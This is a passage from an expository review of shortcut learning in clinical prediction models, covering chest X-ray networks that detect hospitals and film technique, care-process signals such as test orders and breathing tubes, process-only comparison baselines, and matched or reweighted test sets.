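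The researchers found the reason only when they looked through the films themselves. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were stored with black and white reversed.

They also tested whether networks exploit differences between hospitals. Each training group had 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new films from those hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, but widening the gap between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates clearly raised the AUC there without improving it in Indiana.

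During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive and negative X-rays from entirely different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with negative X-rays from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

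Networks trained on a second dataset also performed poorly on outside films, even though that dataset came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain. Its positive and negative films still came from different collections. Performance still dropped when the researchers used simpler networks, and when they counted films as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on them.

They then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative film and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative film, where they tended to appear in positive films, raised the odds about 700-fold.

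A test at another hospital can miss such shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also tell AP from PA films at new hospitals. If COVID-19 patients are more likely to have AP films everywhere, a network that relies on the view will keep part of its accuracy at any hospital. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply films from both COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative patients.

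Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative films. They detected both in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The positive and negative films in those three could still differ in other ways, such as the view.

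### Hospital signatures in models of survival and cancer risk

Setting signals also affect models that predict patients' later outcomes. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied microscope slides of tumours from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection built from many hospitals' contributions. Hospitals preserve, stain and scan tissue differently, and a network could identify which hospital had submitted a slide with an AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer.

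Differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the hospital signature in the slides, since a network trained to identify the hospital from clinical characteristics instead had an average AUC of only 0.623. Standard methods of evening out the stain colours did not remove the signature, and the average AUC for identifying the hospital from slides stayed above 0.85.

For four of the six cancers, the hospitals also differed in how many patients survived three years without their disease getting worse. To find out whether this inflated the models' measured accuracy, Howard and colleagues split the patients into training and test data in two ways. The usual split ignores hospital, so slides from the same hospital appear in both sets. The other keeps each hospital's slides together, so the model is always tested on hospitals it has not seen.

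When the researchers trained and tested the models on different hospitals, the AUC for three-year progression-free survival fell from 0.589 to 0.485 for squamous lung cancer and from 0.614 to 0.548 for head and neck cancer. Both models were already weak, and the one for lung cancer became no better than guessing. Predictions of features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade, changed little. Of the 56 tumour and patient characteristics that the models could predict in the usual test, they could no longer predict 20.

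A patient's hospital may predict survival for good medical reasons. Howard and colleagues point out that hospitals in the collection differ in their patients' age and cancer stage, and probably in the treatments they offer. But a model can learn which hospitals have better survival without learning to assess the tumour.

A network trained on a medical task still encodes the institution's signature. *Biased data, biased AI* used 8,579 slides from the same collection, to which more than 140 institutions had contributed. Image features from a network trained on non-medical pictures identified the institution with 70% accuracy, compared with more than 86% for features from a network of the same design trained to classify cancers.

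A model can use the date of an image as a shortcut even if patients are no sicker in one year than in another. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*, trained a network to predict breast cancer from 25,511 screening mammograms taken between 2013 and 2020. Machines and procedures change, and a separate network could infer the year of a mammogram with an AUC of 0.83.

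The original follow-up ended in August 2020. A woman who had a mammogram in 2019 counted as a case if doctors found cancer by then, but otherwise she could not count as cancer-free because five years had not passed. All the recent mammograms in the five-year test therefore belonged to women with cancer. The mammogram date alone predicted cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.96, and the network, which received only the images, reached 0.86.

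Xu and colleagues then extended the follow-up to August 2025 and retrained the network. The date's AUC fell to 0.55 and the network's to 0.68. The mammograms were the same, which means that much of the original accuracy had come from how the study recorded outcomes.

### Technique and devices as predictors of death

The closest studies do not show that film technique or devices alone predict death better than measured physiology.

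*The hanging chin sign as a mortality predictor in geriatric patients* offers the closest evidence on film technique. Among older patients in an emergency department, those with AP films died sooner than those with PA films. Only the AP view and a chin that hung low enough to appear on the chest film were significantly associated with death at every time point, from the hospital stay to the end of follow-up, which averaged 300 days. A high score on APOP, a risk score for older emergency patients, was significantly associated with death only over the whole follow-up.

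This does not show that film technique is the better predictor. A statistically significant variable can still rank patients less accurately than a non-significant one. A hanging chin may also be a sign of weakness or drowsiness, in which case it reflects the patient's condition as much as technique.

*An empirical study of using radiology reports and images* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covered 9,928 intensive-care patients, of whom 22% died in the unit. Radiologists mentioned support devices in their reports for 43.8% of the patients who died and 34.5% of those who survived. The link between devices and death remained statistically significant after adjustment for other findings on the X-ray.

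These percentages imply that a model given only the presence or absence of a device would have an AUC of about 0.55. A standard severity score, based mainly on vital signs and blood tests, reached 0.747 on the C-index, a version of AUC that accounts for when patients died. Physiology was therefore a much better predictor than device presence. However, devices are common in intensive care, and the label did not distinguish a breathing tube from a pacemaker. A model given the exact devices each patient had might do better, especially if it also covered patients on ordinary wards.

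Lin and colleagues also combined the measurements behind the severity score with features from the X-ray image. This raised the C-index from 0.755 to 0.775, though the uncertainty around both figures is larger than the gain. They did not train a model on devices alone, so it is unclear how much of any improvement came from the devices and how much from the lungs.

Other studies suggest that films can help predict death even without differences in technique. Gok, Cavus and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality Prediction from Patient's First Day PAAC Radiograph*, used films from 510 patients in one intensive care unit. Staff took every film with a portable machine while the patient was lying down, so the technique could not distinguish survivors from patients who died. The best model using ten selected features had an AUC of 0.88 on 100 test patients. Devices were not among the features, but some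 features measured image texture, which tubes and wires could affect.

*Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality From Chest Radiographs* (Lu, Ivanov and colleagues, 2019) used X-rays from two cancer screening trials with 10,464 and 5,493 participants. Its network identified people at high long-term risk of death, even after adjustment for radiologists' findings and standard risk factors. People who attend screening seldom have breathing tubes or need bedside X-rays, so those signals are unlikely to explain the result. Differences between the trials' hospitals could still have contributed.

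### A breathing tube as evidence of illness

Doctors usually put a breathing tube into patients who cannot breathe adequately on their own, so the tube is evidence of severe illness. A model that gives these patients a high risk of death will often be right. A doctor making the same forecast would also use the tube, so relying on it does not by itself make a model faulty.

A tube visible on an X-ray is there because someone has already recognised the illness. A model can fairly rely on the tube if its developer claims only that it predicts death accurately, but accuracy gained this way does not support a claim that the model detects signs of disease that experts miss.

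The risk indicated by a breathing tube also depends on local practice. Some patients have one briefly after a planned operation and are in little danger. A hospital that uses breathing tubes early will have healthier patients with tubes than a hospital that waits, so a model trained at one may misjudge the risk at the other.

The usefulness of a chest drain as a signal depends on the model's purpose. It doesn't help diagnose a collapsed lung, because the doctor who inserted it had already made the diagnosis. For predicting death, it could indicate a higher or lower risk, since it shows that the patient had a dangerous condition and that doctors have treated it.

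The case for using side markers to predict outcomes is much weaker. The letter in the corner of the film doesn't depend on how sick the patient is, so it can help a model only by identifying where the film came from.

Calculating a model's AUC separately for patients with and without a breathing tube can show how much the model depends on the tube. The tube's presence cannot help to rank patients within either group. If the model still ranks them well, it is using other information, which could be another care-process signal, such as a chest drain or the style of a side marker.

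## Building a comparison model from care-process data alone

A process-only baseline is a model that uses all the care-process signals together, such as the presence of a breathing tube and the hour of a blood test, but leaves out the patient's measurements. Checking these signals one at a time would leave the others in place. If a developer reports an AUC of 0.90 for predicting death, that result is much weaker evidence that the model relies on the patient's measurements when the baseline reaches 0.89 on the same patients than when it reaches 0.60.

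The procedure has five steps.

1. List every input that the full model receives.
2. Trace who or what produced each input, and sort the inputs into care-process data and measured values.
3. Train one model on the care-process data, one on the measured values and one on both.
4. Test all three on the same patients, none of whom appeared in the training data.
5. Subtract the scores. The AUC of the combined model minus that of the process model is what the measurements add. The AUC of the combined model minus that of the values model is what the care process adds.

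### Tracing the inputs

Sorting the inputs needs the most attention, because a variable's name may not show where it came from. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) describes a model whose laboratory variables, including pH, lactate and creatinine, are counts of how many times staff ran each test in the first 24 hours, not the results. The researchers chose counts to capture the intensity of care, but a reader who saw "lactate" in a list of inputs could easily mistake it for a physiological measurement.

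The same model also used each patient's worst vital signs and laboratory results from the first day, which form part of a standard severity score. These are real measurements of the patient, but they also partly reflect the care process, because the worst of twelve blood pressure readings tends to be more extreme than the worst of three, even if the two patients are equally sick.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues sort the data in a patient's record by whether a clinician made a deliberate choice. Their clinician-initiated data include prescriptions, diagnoses, referrals and any test order that is not routine for that kind of patient. A test result never counts as clinician-initiated, even when the order does. They exclude routine orders from this category, but a process-only baseline should include them because they can identify a ward or hospital and so act as setting signals.

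Some inputs, such as diagnosis codes, belong in none of the three models. Hospitals usually finalise these codes after the patient has left, so using them to predict death during the same stay is leakage and would make a baseline look much stronger than it is. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on diagnosis codes alone and reached AUCs of 0.971 to 0.976 for death in hospital. The most important codes included brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care. They also found that 37 of 92 studies had used such codes to predict outcomes of the same admission from MIMIC, a family of public databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

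Developers can also leave out a simple input, the time since the patient's stay began. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) used data from two hospital systems, originally released for a sepsis prediction competition. A model using only the number of hours since the stay began reached an AUC of 0.728. Adding the number of measurements raised it to 0.761, and adding the clinical values as well raised it to 0.779. A model with the values and counts but without the hours reached only 0.681. All three models in a comparison therefore need the same time input, or the difference between them will partly reflect which models had it.

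The audit also shows why test patients must not appear in the training data. In one hospital system, researchers filled gaps in each patient's data by carrying the last known values forward. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.923 when the training and test data shared patients, and 0.741 when they did not. Without the carried-forward values, sharing patients raised the AUC by only 0.045. Sharing patients can therefore inflate one model's AUC much more than another's in a comparison.

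### First-day billing charges

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues built the largest process-only baseline, using 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their data came from bills, which list what the hospital did for a patient and what it used, but contain no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. One heart attack patient's first-day charges included an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests, a blood culture, aspirin and a room with heart monitoring.

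The researchers trained three models. The first used only demographic data, such as age, sex and type of insurance. The second added details known on arrival, including the admitting doctor's specialty and whether the admission was an emergency. The third added every charge up to midnight on the day of admission. All three covered only patients who stayed more than one day.

The benchmark for the charges model, published by Rajkomar and colleagues in 2018, used full electronic records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

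| Outcome | First-day charges (AUC) | Full-record benchmark (AUC) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

When predicting death, the charges model ranks 11% of pairs of patients in the wrong order, more than twice the benchmark's 5%. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the charges model as only modestly worse, which is generous for this outcome. Still, 0.89 is a high score for a model built without heart rate data.

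The comparison is indirect because the two models used data from different patients. The benchmark covered 216,221 patients at two hospitals, with a model tuned for each, while a single charges model covered all 973 hospitals. The benchmark also had a full 24 hours of data. The bills gave only the date of each charge, so the charges model had half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm. The order of events within the day was also unreliable, because the data supplier had altered it to protect privacy.

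The bills also contained far less data, with about 100 events per admission compared with more than 200,000 data points per patient in the full records. The benchmark's developers used more than 201,000 hours of processor time on their models, whereas Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained theirs in less than a day and deliberately did little tuning.

Most of these differences put the charges model at a disadvantage, so a fairer test might narrow the gap. But the mix of patients could have widened or narrowed it. A national collection of hospitals contains many patients at very low risk and some at very high risk, which can make ranking them easier, as it did when Zech and colleagues pooled two hospitals' X-rays. The benchmark included orders and prescriptions as well as measurements, so the gap of 0.06 does not measure what physiology adds.

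Another experiment suggests that the meaning of an order depends on the diagnosis. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained one model on heart attack patients only and another on all patients, then tested both on heart attack patients from 2018. The specialised model did better, despite training on far fewer patients. The researchers suggest that once doctors have diagnosed a disease that has a standard treatment, departures from that treatment become informative.

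They propose their scores as a minimum that other models should exceed before developers claim that their models can guide doctors' decisions about individual patients. The principle is sound, but the scores do not carry over to other groups of patients, so each claim needs a baseline built for the patients it covers. In an intensive care unit, for example, where everyone receives close attention, a process-only baseline may score well below 0.89, and a model with an AUC of 0.85 could still be learning a good deal from physiology.

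### Orders and results for the same patients

In a July 2026 preprint, researchers made the direct comparison with MIMIC-IV, the current version of the Boston database. Of 305,732 hospital admissions, they kept 45,805 for testing, and 1,088 of those ended in death. One model used patterns of test ordering, another used laboratory results and vital signs, and a third used both. The main models used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.

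| Outcome | Orders (AUC) | Values (AUC) | Both (AUC) | Orders add to values | Values add to orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| Sepsis | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.006 | 0.053 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

For death, the orders model ranked 9.5% of pairs wrongly. Adding the values reduced this to 6.6%, removing almost a third of the errors. The values model ranked 6.8% of pairs wrongly, and adding the orders removed only about 3% of those errors. This raised the AUC by 0.002, which is small compared with the uncertainty of about ±0.007 in each AUC.

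The two sources overlap heavily. The combined model's AUC is 0.434 higher than guessing would give. Of that improvement, 0.002 is available only from the orders and 0.029 only from the values. The remaining 0.403, or 93%, is available from either. These shares are approximate because AUC doesn't divide neatly into parts.

Physiology adds most for kidney injury, at 0.053. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury mainly from a rise in creatinine, which is one of the measured values. For readmission, the measurements add almost nothing to the orders, and neither source predicts well. This comparison would give little support to a claim that a readmission model had found new signs of disease in these laboratory results.

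Part of the orders model's score may come from baseline features, such as the patient's age, that do not change during the stay. The combined model used these features, and they accounted for 27% to 40% of its sepsis predictions, depending on the group of patients. The researchers also gave them to a recurrent neural network, along with the number of measurements in each four-hour period, and it reached an AUC of 0.912 for death. The main orders model, which reached 0.905, probably had them too. A fourth model with only the baseline features would show how much they contributed.

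For some outcomes, the care process also helps to define the label. Standard definitions of sepsis rely partly on whether doctors gave antibiotics, so a model with antibiotic data as an input is given part of the label. When the researchers removed the antibiotic inputs, the AUC for sepsis fell from 0.913 to 0.897 in the orders model and from 0.926 to 0.918 in the combined model. When they removed the creatinine-order inputs for kidney injury, the AUC of the orders model fell by less than 0.002.

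A baseline's score also depends on which patients and inputs researchers include. Another team studied sepsis in 65,241 intensive-care stays from the same database, and registered its thresholds in March 2026, before it had access to any data. Its model of care intensity had to exceed an AUC of 0.70 to support the idea that sepsis models mainly learn from clinicians' behaviour. Logistic regression reached 0.660, below the threshold. A more flexible model, which the team ran as a secondary check, reached 0.729.

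Both scores are far below the 0.912 from the July preprint. One likely reason is that only about a fifth of the preprint's admissions included any time in intensive care. Across a whole hospital, ordering patterns can separate intensive-care patients from other patients, who are much less likely to have sepsis. That separation doesn't help a model when every patient is in intensive care. The two teams also chose different care-process inputs, and the preprint's included antibiotics.

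When the second team removed the care-intensity inputs from its full model, the AUC fell by only 0.003. In a database covering 208 hospitals, the same step lowered the AUC by 0.076. Care-process data can therefore add a negligible amount in one hospital and a substantial amount in a group of hospitals. Pike (2026) likewise found in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* that the benefit of observation patterns varied when models were transferred between hospitals.

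### Similar scores and overlapping information

A process-only baseline can score well even when the full model does not rely on the care process. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for every patient whose blood pressure falls below a certain level, and for nobody else. A model given only whether each patient had the test and a model given only whether each patient's pressure fell below that level will make the same predictions and have the same AUC. A full model given both inputs could use either one, and we could not tell which from its AUC.

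The difference would appear only if blood pressure and lactate orders were no longer linked, for example if the hospital began testing everyone's lactate on arrival. A model that had learned from the orders would then start rating everyone as high risk, while the predictions of a model that had learned from blood pressure would not change. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues leave open which signal such models use, writing that models with scores similar to theirs "may derive their signal by looking over clinician's shoulders".

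A combined model can rely heavily on orders even if it would perform almost as well without them, so a small gain in AUC doesn't show that the model hardly uses them. In the July preprint, orders added only 0.002 to the AUC for sepsis. The researchers then computed Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs that produced it. Orders accounted for 18% of the total among patients whose results and ordering patterns were both normal, and 41% among patients for whom both were abnormal.

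Added value and reliance are separate quantities. Added value is the information, if any, that measured physiology adds to the care-process data. Reliance depends on what a particular model learned. Two models with the same inputs and the same AUC can differ in reliance, and only the one that relies on orders will fail when ordering habits change.

For a claim that a model detects more than experts do, the more useful figure is usually how much the measured values improve on a prediction made from the orders alone. If the gain is close to zero, the measurements added nothing to the care-process data. A large gain means the measurements contain predictive information that staff behaviour did not reveal, or at least that the chosen care-process inputs did not record. A weak baseline inflates the gain, which gives developers an incentive to build one carelessly. The recurrent network in the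 July preprint raised the orders-only AUC for death by 0.006 over the main type of model by using the counts in more detail.

### Orders hidden in missing results

A values model is meant to exclude information about the care process, but the gaps in a table of results show which tests nobody ordered. In Shahin and colleagues' example of four patients, filling those gaps with −1 preserved every ordering decision. A values model built this way uses some of the same information as the process model, which makes the care process seem to add less than it does.

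Many models receive this information by design. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) notes that developers typically use missingness as an input or as an additional training signal. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes the number of visits, the time since the last visit and indicators of missing tests as common stand-ins for the patient's condition. GRU-D, a widely used neural network, takes both the results and a grid of ones and zeros marking which measurements exist, so it would be wrong to call it a values model.

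The values model in the July preprint probably also received some information about the orders. LightGBM accepts empty cells and learns which branch of each decision tree to send them down, so it can use a missing lactate result as a predictor. Filling the gaps with a typical value might not prevent this, because a decision tree can separate out the patients who have exactly that value.

The preprint's logistic regression models offer a rough check on whether LightGBM was getting information about orders from missing values. Logistic regression needs every missing value filled in, and it cannot easily single out a fill value in the middle of the range. If LightGBM was using the gaps this way, adding orders should help logistic regression more, and it did. Orders added 0.005 for death, 0.019 for kidney injury and 0.015 for sepsis, compared with 0.002, 0.006 and 0.002 for LightGBM. For sepsis,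 logistic regression did slightly better with orders alone (0.902) than with values alone (0.897).

This suggests an explanation but doesn't prove it, because logistic regression also struggles with measurements that are dangerous when either high or low, such as the white blood cell count. The orders may be compensating for that weakness rather than supplying information that LightGBM had found in the missing values.

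The antibiotic test gives firmer evidence of a different overlap. When the researchers removed the antibiotic inputs, the AUC of the values model for sepsis fell from 0.923 to 0.915. The drop shows that the values model had been using those inputs, although antibiotics are a treatment and not a measurement. Without them, adding the orders to the values raises the AUC by 0.003. Adding the values to the orders raises it by 0.021, up from 0.014, so removing one shared care-process input increased the apparent contribution of physiology by half.

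To check whether the values model's inputs show which tests were ordered, developers can fill in any missing values and train another model to predict from those inputs which tests each patient had. If that model succeeds, the values model has access to the same information. A cleaner comparison would use only measurements that nearly every patient has, such as vital signs taken on arrival, but this discards the specialised tests that may be most informative about the disease.

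### Language models given test times without results

Large language models make the separation easier in one respect, because a record written as text can omit a result. *MILM* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2026) wrote out each patient's first 24 hours in intensive care as a list of entries, each with the time, the name of the test and the result. Radiology reports or nursing-style care notes appeared in the same list, with their text in place of a number.

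Chung and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in two stages. In the first stage, each entry included only its time and name, so the model had to predict death or length of stay from the pattern of testing. In the second stage, the model trained on the complete entries. They compared it with a model trained on the complete entries from the start.

With all the results available, the two-stage model scored slightly higher than the directly trained model. Its AUC for death in MIMIC-IV was 0.813, compared with 0.808 for the directly trained model and 0.698 for Qwen3-4B without medical training. In eICU, a database from many American hospitals, the two-stage model reached 0.725 and the directly trained model 0.711. The differences between the two trained models are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

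After the first stage, the model predicted outcomes from times and names alone substantially better than the untrained model did. The directly trained model did no better than the untrained one in MIMIC-IV when the researchers withheld the values. It had never seen entries without values during training, so its failure does not show that the times and names were uninformative. A process-only baseline therefore needs its own training, because a developer who only deletes the values from a finished model's input will underestimate how well the care process predicts outcomes.

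Chung and colleagues also tested how to handle results that are still pending when a doctor asks for a prediction, a routine situation in hospitals. At the 24-hour mark, about 3% of laboratory results and 14% of radiology reports had not arrived. The researchers either deleted these entries or kept the test's time and name without the result. For the two-stage model, keeping them raised the AUC for death from 0.795 to 0.803 but lowered the AUC for length of stay from 0.776 to 0.771.

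The gain in predicting death comes almost entirely from care-process information, since the model's input includes the fact that someone ordered a test or scan but not the result. However, the test set was small, with about 510 stays and 130 deaths, and the gain is about as large as the variation between runs.

The choice of patients probably weakened the signal. The MIMIC-IV group included only patients with at least 64 laboratory measurements and between two and six radiology reports in the first day. About 26% of these patients died, compared with 2.3% of all admissions in the July preprint. Because they had all received intensive testing, the amount of testing could do less to separate those who died from those who survived.

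## Holding the care process constant in the test set

Developers can separate care-process data from measured values in a table but not in an X-ray, where the same pixels contain both. Cropping does not separate them either, since Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of a chest X-ray.

Developers can still build a process-only baseline from the records that accompany the images. They cannot build the corresponding values model, because it would need images that showed disease but no trace of how staff took them. Instead, they can keep the model unchanged and alter the test set so that the scanner, ward and technique no longer help the model rank patients. Researchers do this by matching patients on care-process variables, restricting the test to patients whom staff imaged in the same way, or editing the images.

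### Matching patients with and without hip fractures

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used matching to find out what a fracture model had learned. The dataset contained 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. About 3% showed a fracture, according to software that processed the radiologists' reports. The dataset also included five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department, the date and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

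They first checked whether image models could predict these variables from the films. The image models predicted all 19 better than chance, distinguishing the two most common scanner models with an AUC of 1.00 and priority orders from other orders with an AUC of 0.79. The priority isn't printed on the film, so the model must have predicted it from other things, perhaps the scanner and the patient's build.

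The fracture model reached an AUC of 0.78 from the film alone. A process-only baseline, which used hospital variables known when staff took the film, reached 0.89, and adding the film did not improve it.

Badgeley and colleagues kept the image model unchanged and built new test sets to find out which signals the model itself used. For each of the 207 films with a fracture in the original test set, they picked the most similar film without a fracture that they had not already used. They measured similarity with Gower's method, which scores the difference on each variable from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. They built three matched sets, each using more variables than the last, and a fourth set with randomly chosen films for comparison.

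The AUCs in the table come from the published paper. The last two columns come from the counts in a preprint of the same study (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018).

| How the researchers chose films without a fracture | Films | Patients | AUC | Fractures flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test films | 5,970 | 2,256 | 0.78 | 74% | 26% |
| At random | 416 | 275 | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
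| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 252 | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 217 | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 186 | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

Every set contains the same 207 fractures, so the share the model flags hardly changes, but the false alarm rate rises from 23% to 63%. The model gives high scores to many intact hips when the patient and the care process resemble those in a fracture case. With full matching, its AUC of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) is no better than guessing.

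Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem. Adding body mass index, pain and falls to the matching lowered the AUC to 0.67, but it also changed the care process in the test set by evening out the fracture rates on the two busiest scanners. This is consistent with the hospital sending patients with different symptoms to different machines.

The model probably relied on the care process partly because of its design. The researchers shrank each film to 299 by 299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and summarised the output in ten numbers that captured the largest differences between films. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. A thin fracture line may hardly have affected the numbers, and the model had only 572 films with fractures to learn from. The researchers chose this simple design to train and compare many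 models, so the result does not show how well a carefully built fracture detector would do.

Adding the film to a model that had both patient and hospital variables raised its AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. This is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.52, because a film that contained nothing beyond those variables should have added nothing. The film may have made up for gaps in the records, since the researchers had to estimate many missing values.

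Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor who combines the film model's score with what she already knows about the patient. The simulation treated the score and the patient variables as independent evidence and reached an AUC of 0.84. A single model trained on both the film and the patient variables reached 0.86. A doctor who does not know that the score partly reflects a patient's age or recent fall may count that evidence twice.

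### A fracture model that kept its accuracy

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built at the University of Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 on randomly chosen films and remained 0.99 (0.98 to 1.0) on films matched on all available variables. Matching can therefore provide evidence for a model as well as against it.

The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so this test was easier to pass than the one in New York. But the unmatched variables probably don't explain such a high score. They would have to separate broken hips from intact ones almost perfectly, and even the full set of hospital variables in New York reached only 0.89.

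The two models differed in several ways that could explain the results:

- Gale and colleagues had twice as many training films, and 12% of their films showed a fracture, compared with 3% in New York.
- All their patients came from emergency departments, while the New York films also came from wards and clinics. This probably left fewer differences in care for the Adelaide model to exploit.
- People had partly checked the Adelaide fracture labels by hand.
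- One network found the hip joint and cropped the film around it, and a second examined the cropped image at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Cropping removes markings at the edge of the film, and the higher resolution preserves fine detail in the bone.

Badgeley and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so the study does not show which of them mattered most.

### When matching removes signs of disease

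A fall in AUC after matching does not always mean the model relied on the care process. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are severely ill, and 100 of those 200 die, along with 20 of the other 800. Staff take a bedside film of every severely ill patient and of nobody else. A model that uses only the appearance of the lungs correctly sorts the patients into severe and mild cases, which gives it an AUC of 0.86 for death.

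A researcher then matches each patient who died with a survivor who had the same type of film. Both groups now have 100 severe and 20 mild cases. The model's AUC falls to 0.5, although it never used the film technique. This problem, called over-matching, occurs because severity determined the technique, so matching on technique also matched on severity.

The same chain of causes is plausible in real hospitals. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a causal diagram of chest X-rays. Patients with more fluid around the lungs (an effusion) are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them lying down, in the AP view.

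Over-matching is a smaller concern for the hip fracture study than for a study that predicts death. A doctor may be equally worried about two patients who have fallen and send both to the same scanner, even though only one has a broken bone. Matching on the doctor's worry leaves the break visible, so a model that detects breaks should still distinguish the two images. In a study of death, how ill patients are affects both their risk of dying and much of their care, so matching on that care removes some of the differences in illness that a good model should detect.

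Matching can also leave a harder set of X-rays. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, studied this with X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC databases. They trained text models on discharge summaries from each patient's earlier admissions to estimate how likely a finding was before the X-ray was taken. The models predicted a collapsed lung from these summaries alone with an AUC of 0.712.

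The researchers then paired films with and without each finding so that the estimated probabilities were nearly equal. The AUC of an image network fell significantly for all 13 findings, including from 0.879 to 0.722 for collapsed lung and from 0.92 to 0.85 for effusion.

The procedure tended to keep every film that showed the finding and discard most of the others. The films without the finding that remained came from patients whose history most suggested it. Such patients may have other abnormalities that make their films harder to read. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the network had inferred the patients' history from the films or whether the films were harder to read. Some of the false alarms in the fully matched hip fracture set could have the same explanation.

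They also tried reweighting, a milder method that keeps every film but gives more weight to those whose label was unlikely given the patient's history, so that the history no longer predicts the label. Each film's weight is the overall frequency of its label divided by the probability of that label given the history. If 10% of all films show an effusion, a film with an effusion gets a weight of 0.25 (0.1/0.4) if the history implied a 40% chance of one, and 5 (0.1/0.02) if it implied a 2% chance.

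With reweighting, the AUC again fell for all 13 findings, but the fall was statistically significant for only six. Unlike matching, reweighting keeps the easier films, so the milder result suggests that part of the fall after matching occurred because the remaining films were harder. However, the weights are only as accurate as the estimated probabilities, and the significant falls were mostly for findings whose probabilities were comparatively accurate.

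### Small test sets and unrecorded variables

Close matching discards a lot of data. The New York researchers started with 5,970 test films and ended with 411, from only 186 patients. They calculated their confidence interval as if the films were independent, but films of the same patient are often similar, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A different choice of matches could also give a different answer. Researchers can check this by drawing several sets, as in *Slicing Through Bias*, which balanced chest drains between men and women in ten samples of the data.

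Researchers can match only on recorded variables. Badgeley and colleagues point out that the largest public collections of medical images omit how staff acquired each image and other details of the hospital process. Most also lack device labels.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* shows how much work it takes to add such labels. The researchers had drain labels for only some of the films in a large public collection, so they trained a network to label the rest. The network reached an AUC of 0.84 on a test of 60 films. They kept only the films the network was most confident about. A test set built this way will contain mostly obvious cases, and some of its labels will still be wrong.

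A high score after matching is easier to interpret than a low one. It shows that the matched variables cannot explain the model's accuracy, though unrecorded ones still might. A low score could mean that the model relied on the care process, that the matching removed real differences in illness, or that the remaining films were unusually difficult.

### Restricting the test to one kind of film

A simpler approach is to include only patients whom staff imaged in the same way. *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction* (Gok, Çavuş and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to their 2025 study of deaths in a Turkish intensive care unit, did this with 500 patients, of whom 242 died in the unit. As in the earlier study, staff took every film at the bedside with the patient lying down, always with the same model of mobile machine. A prediction model therefore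 cannot gain anything by recognising the technique, the hospital or the manufacturer.

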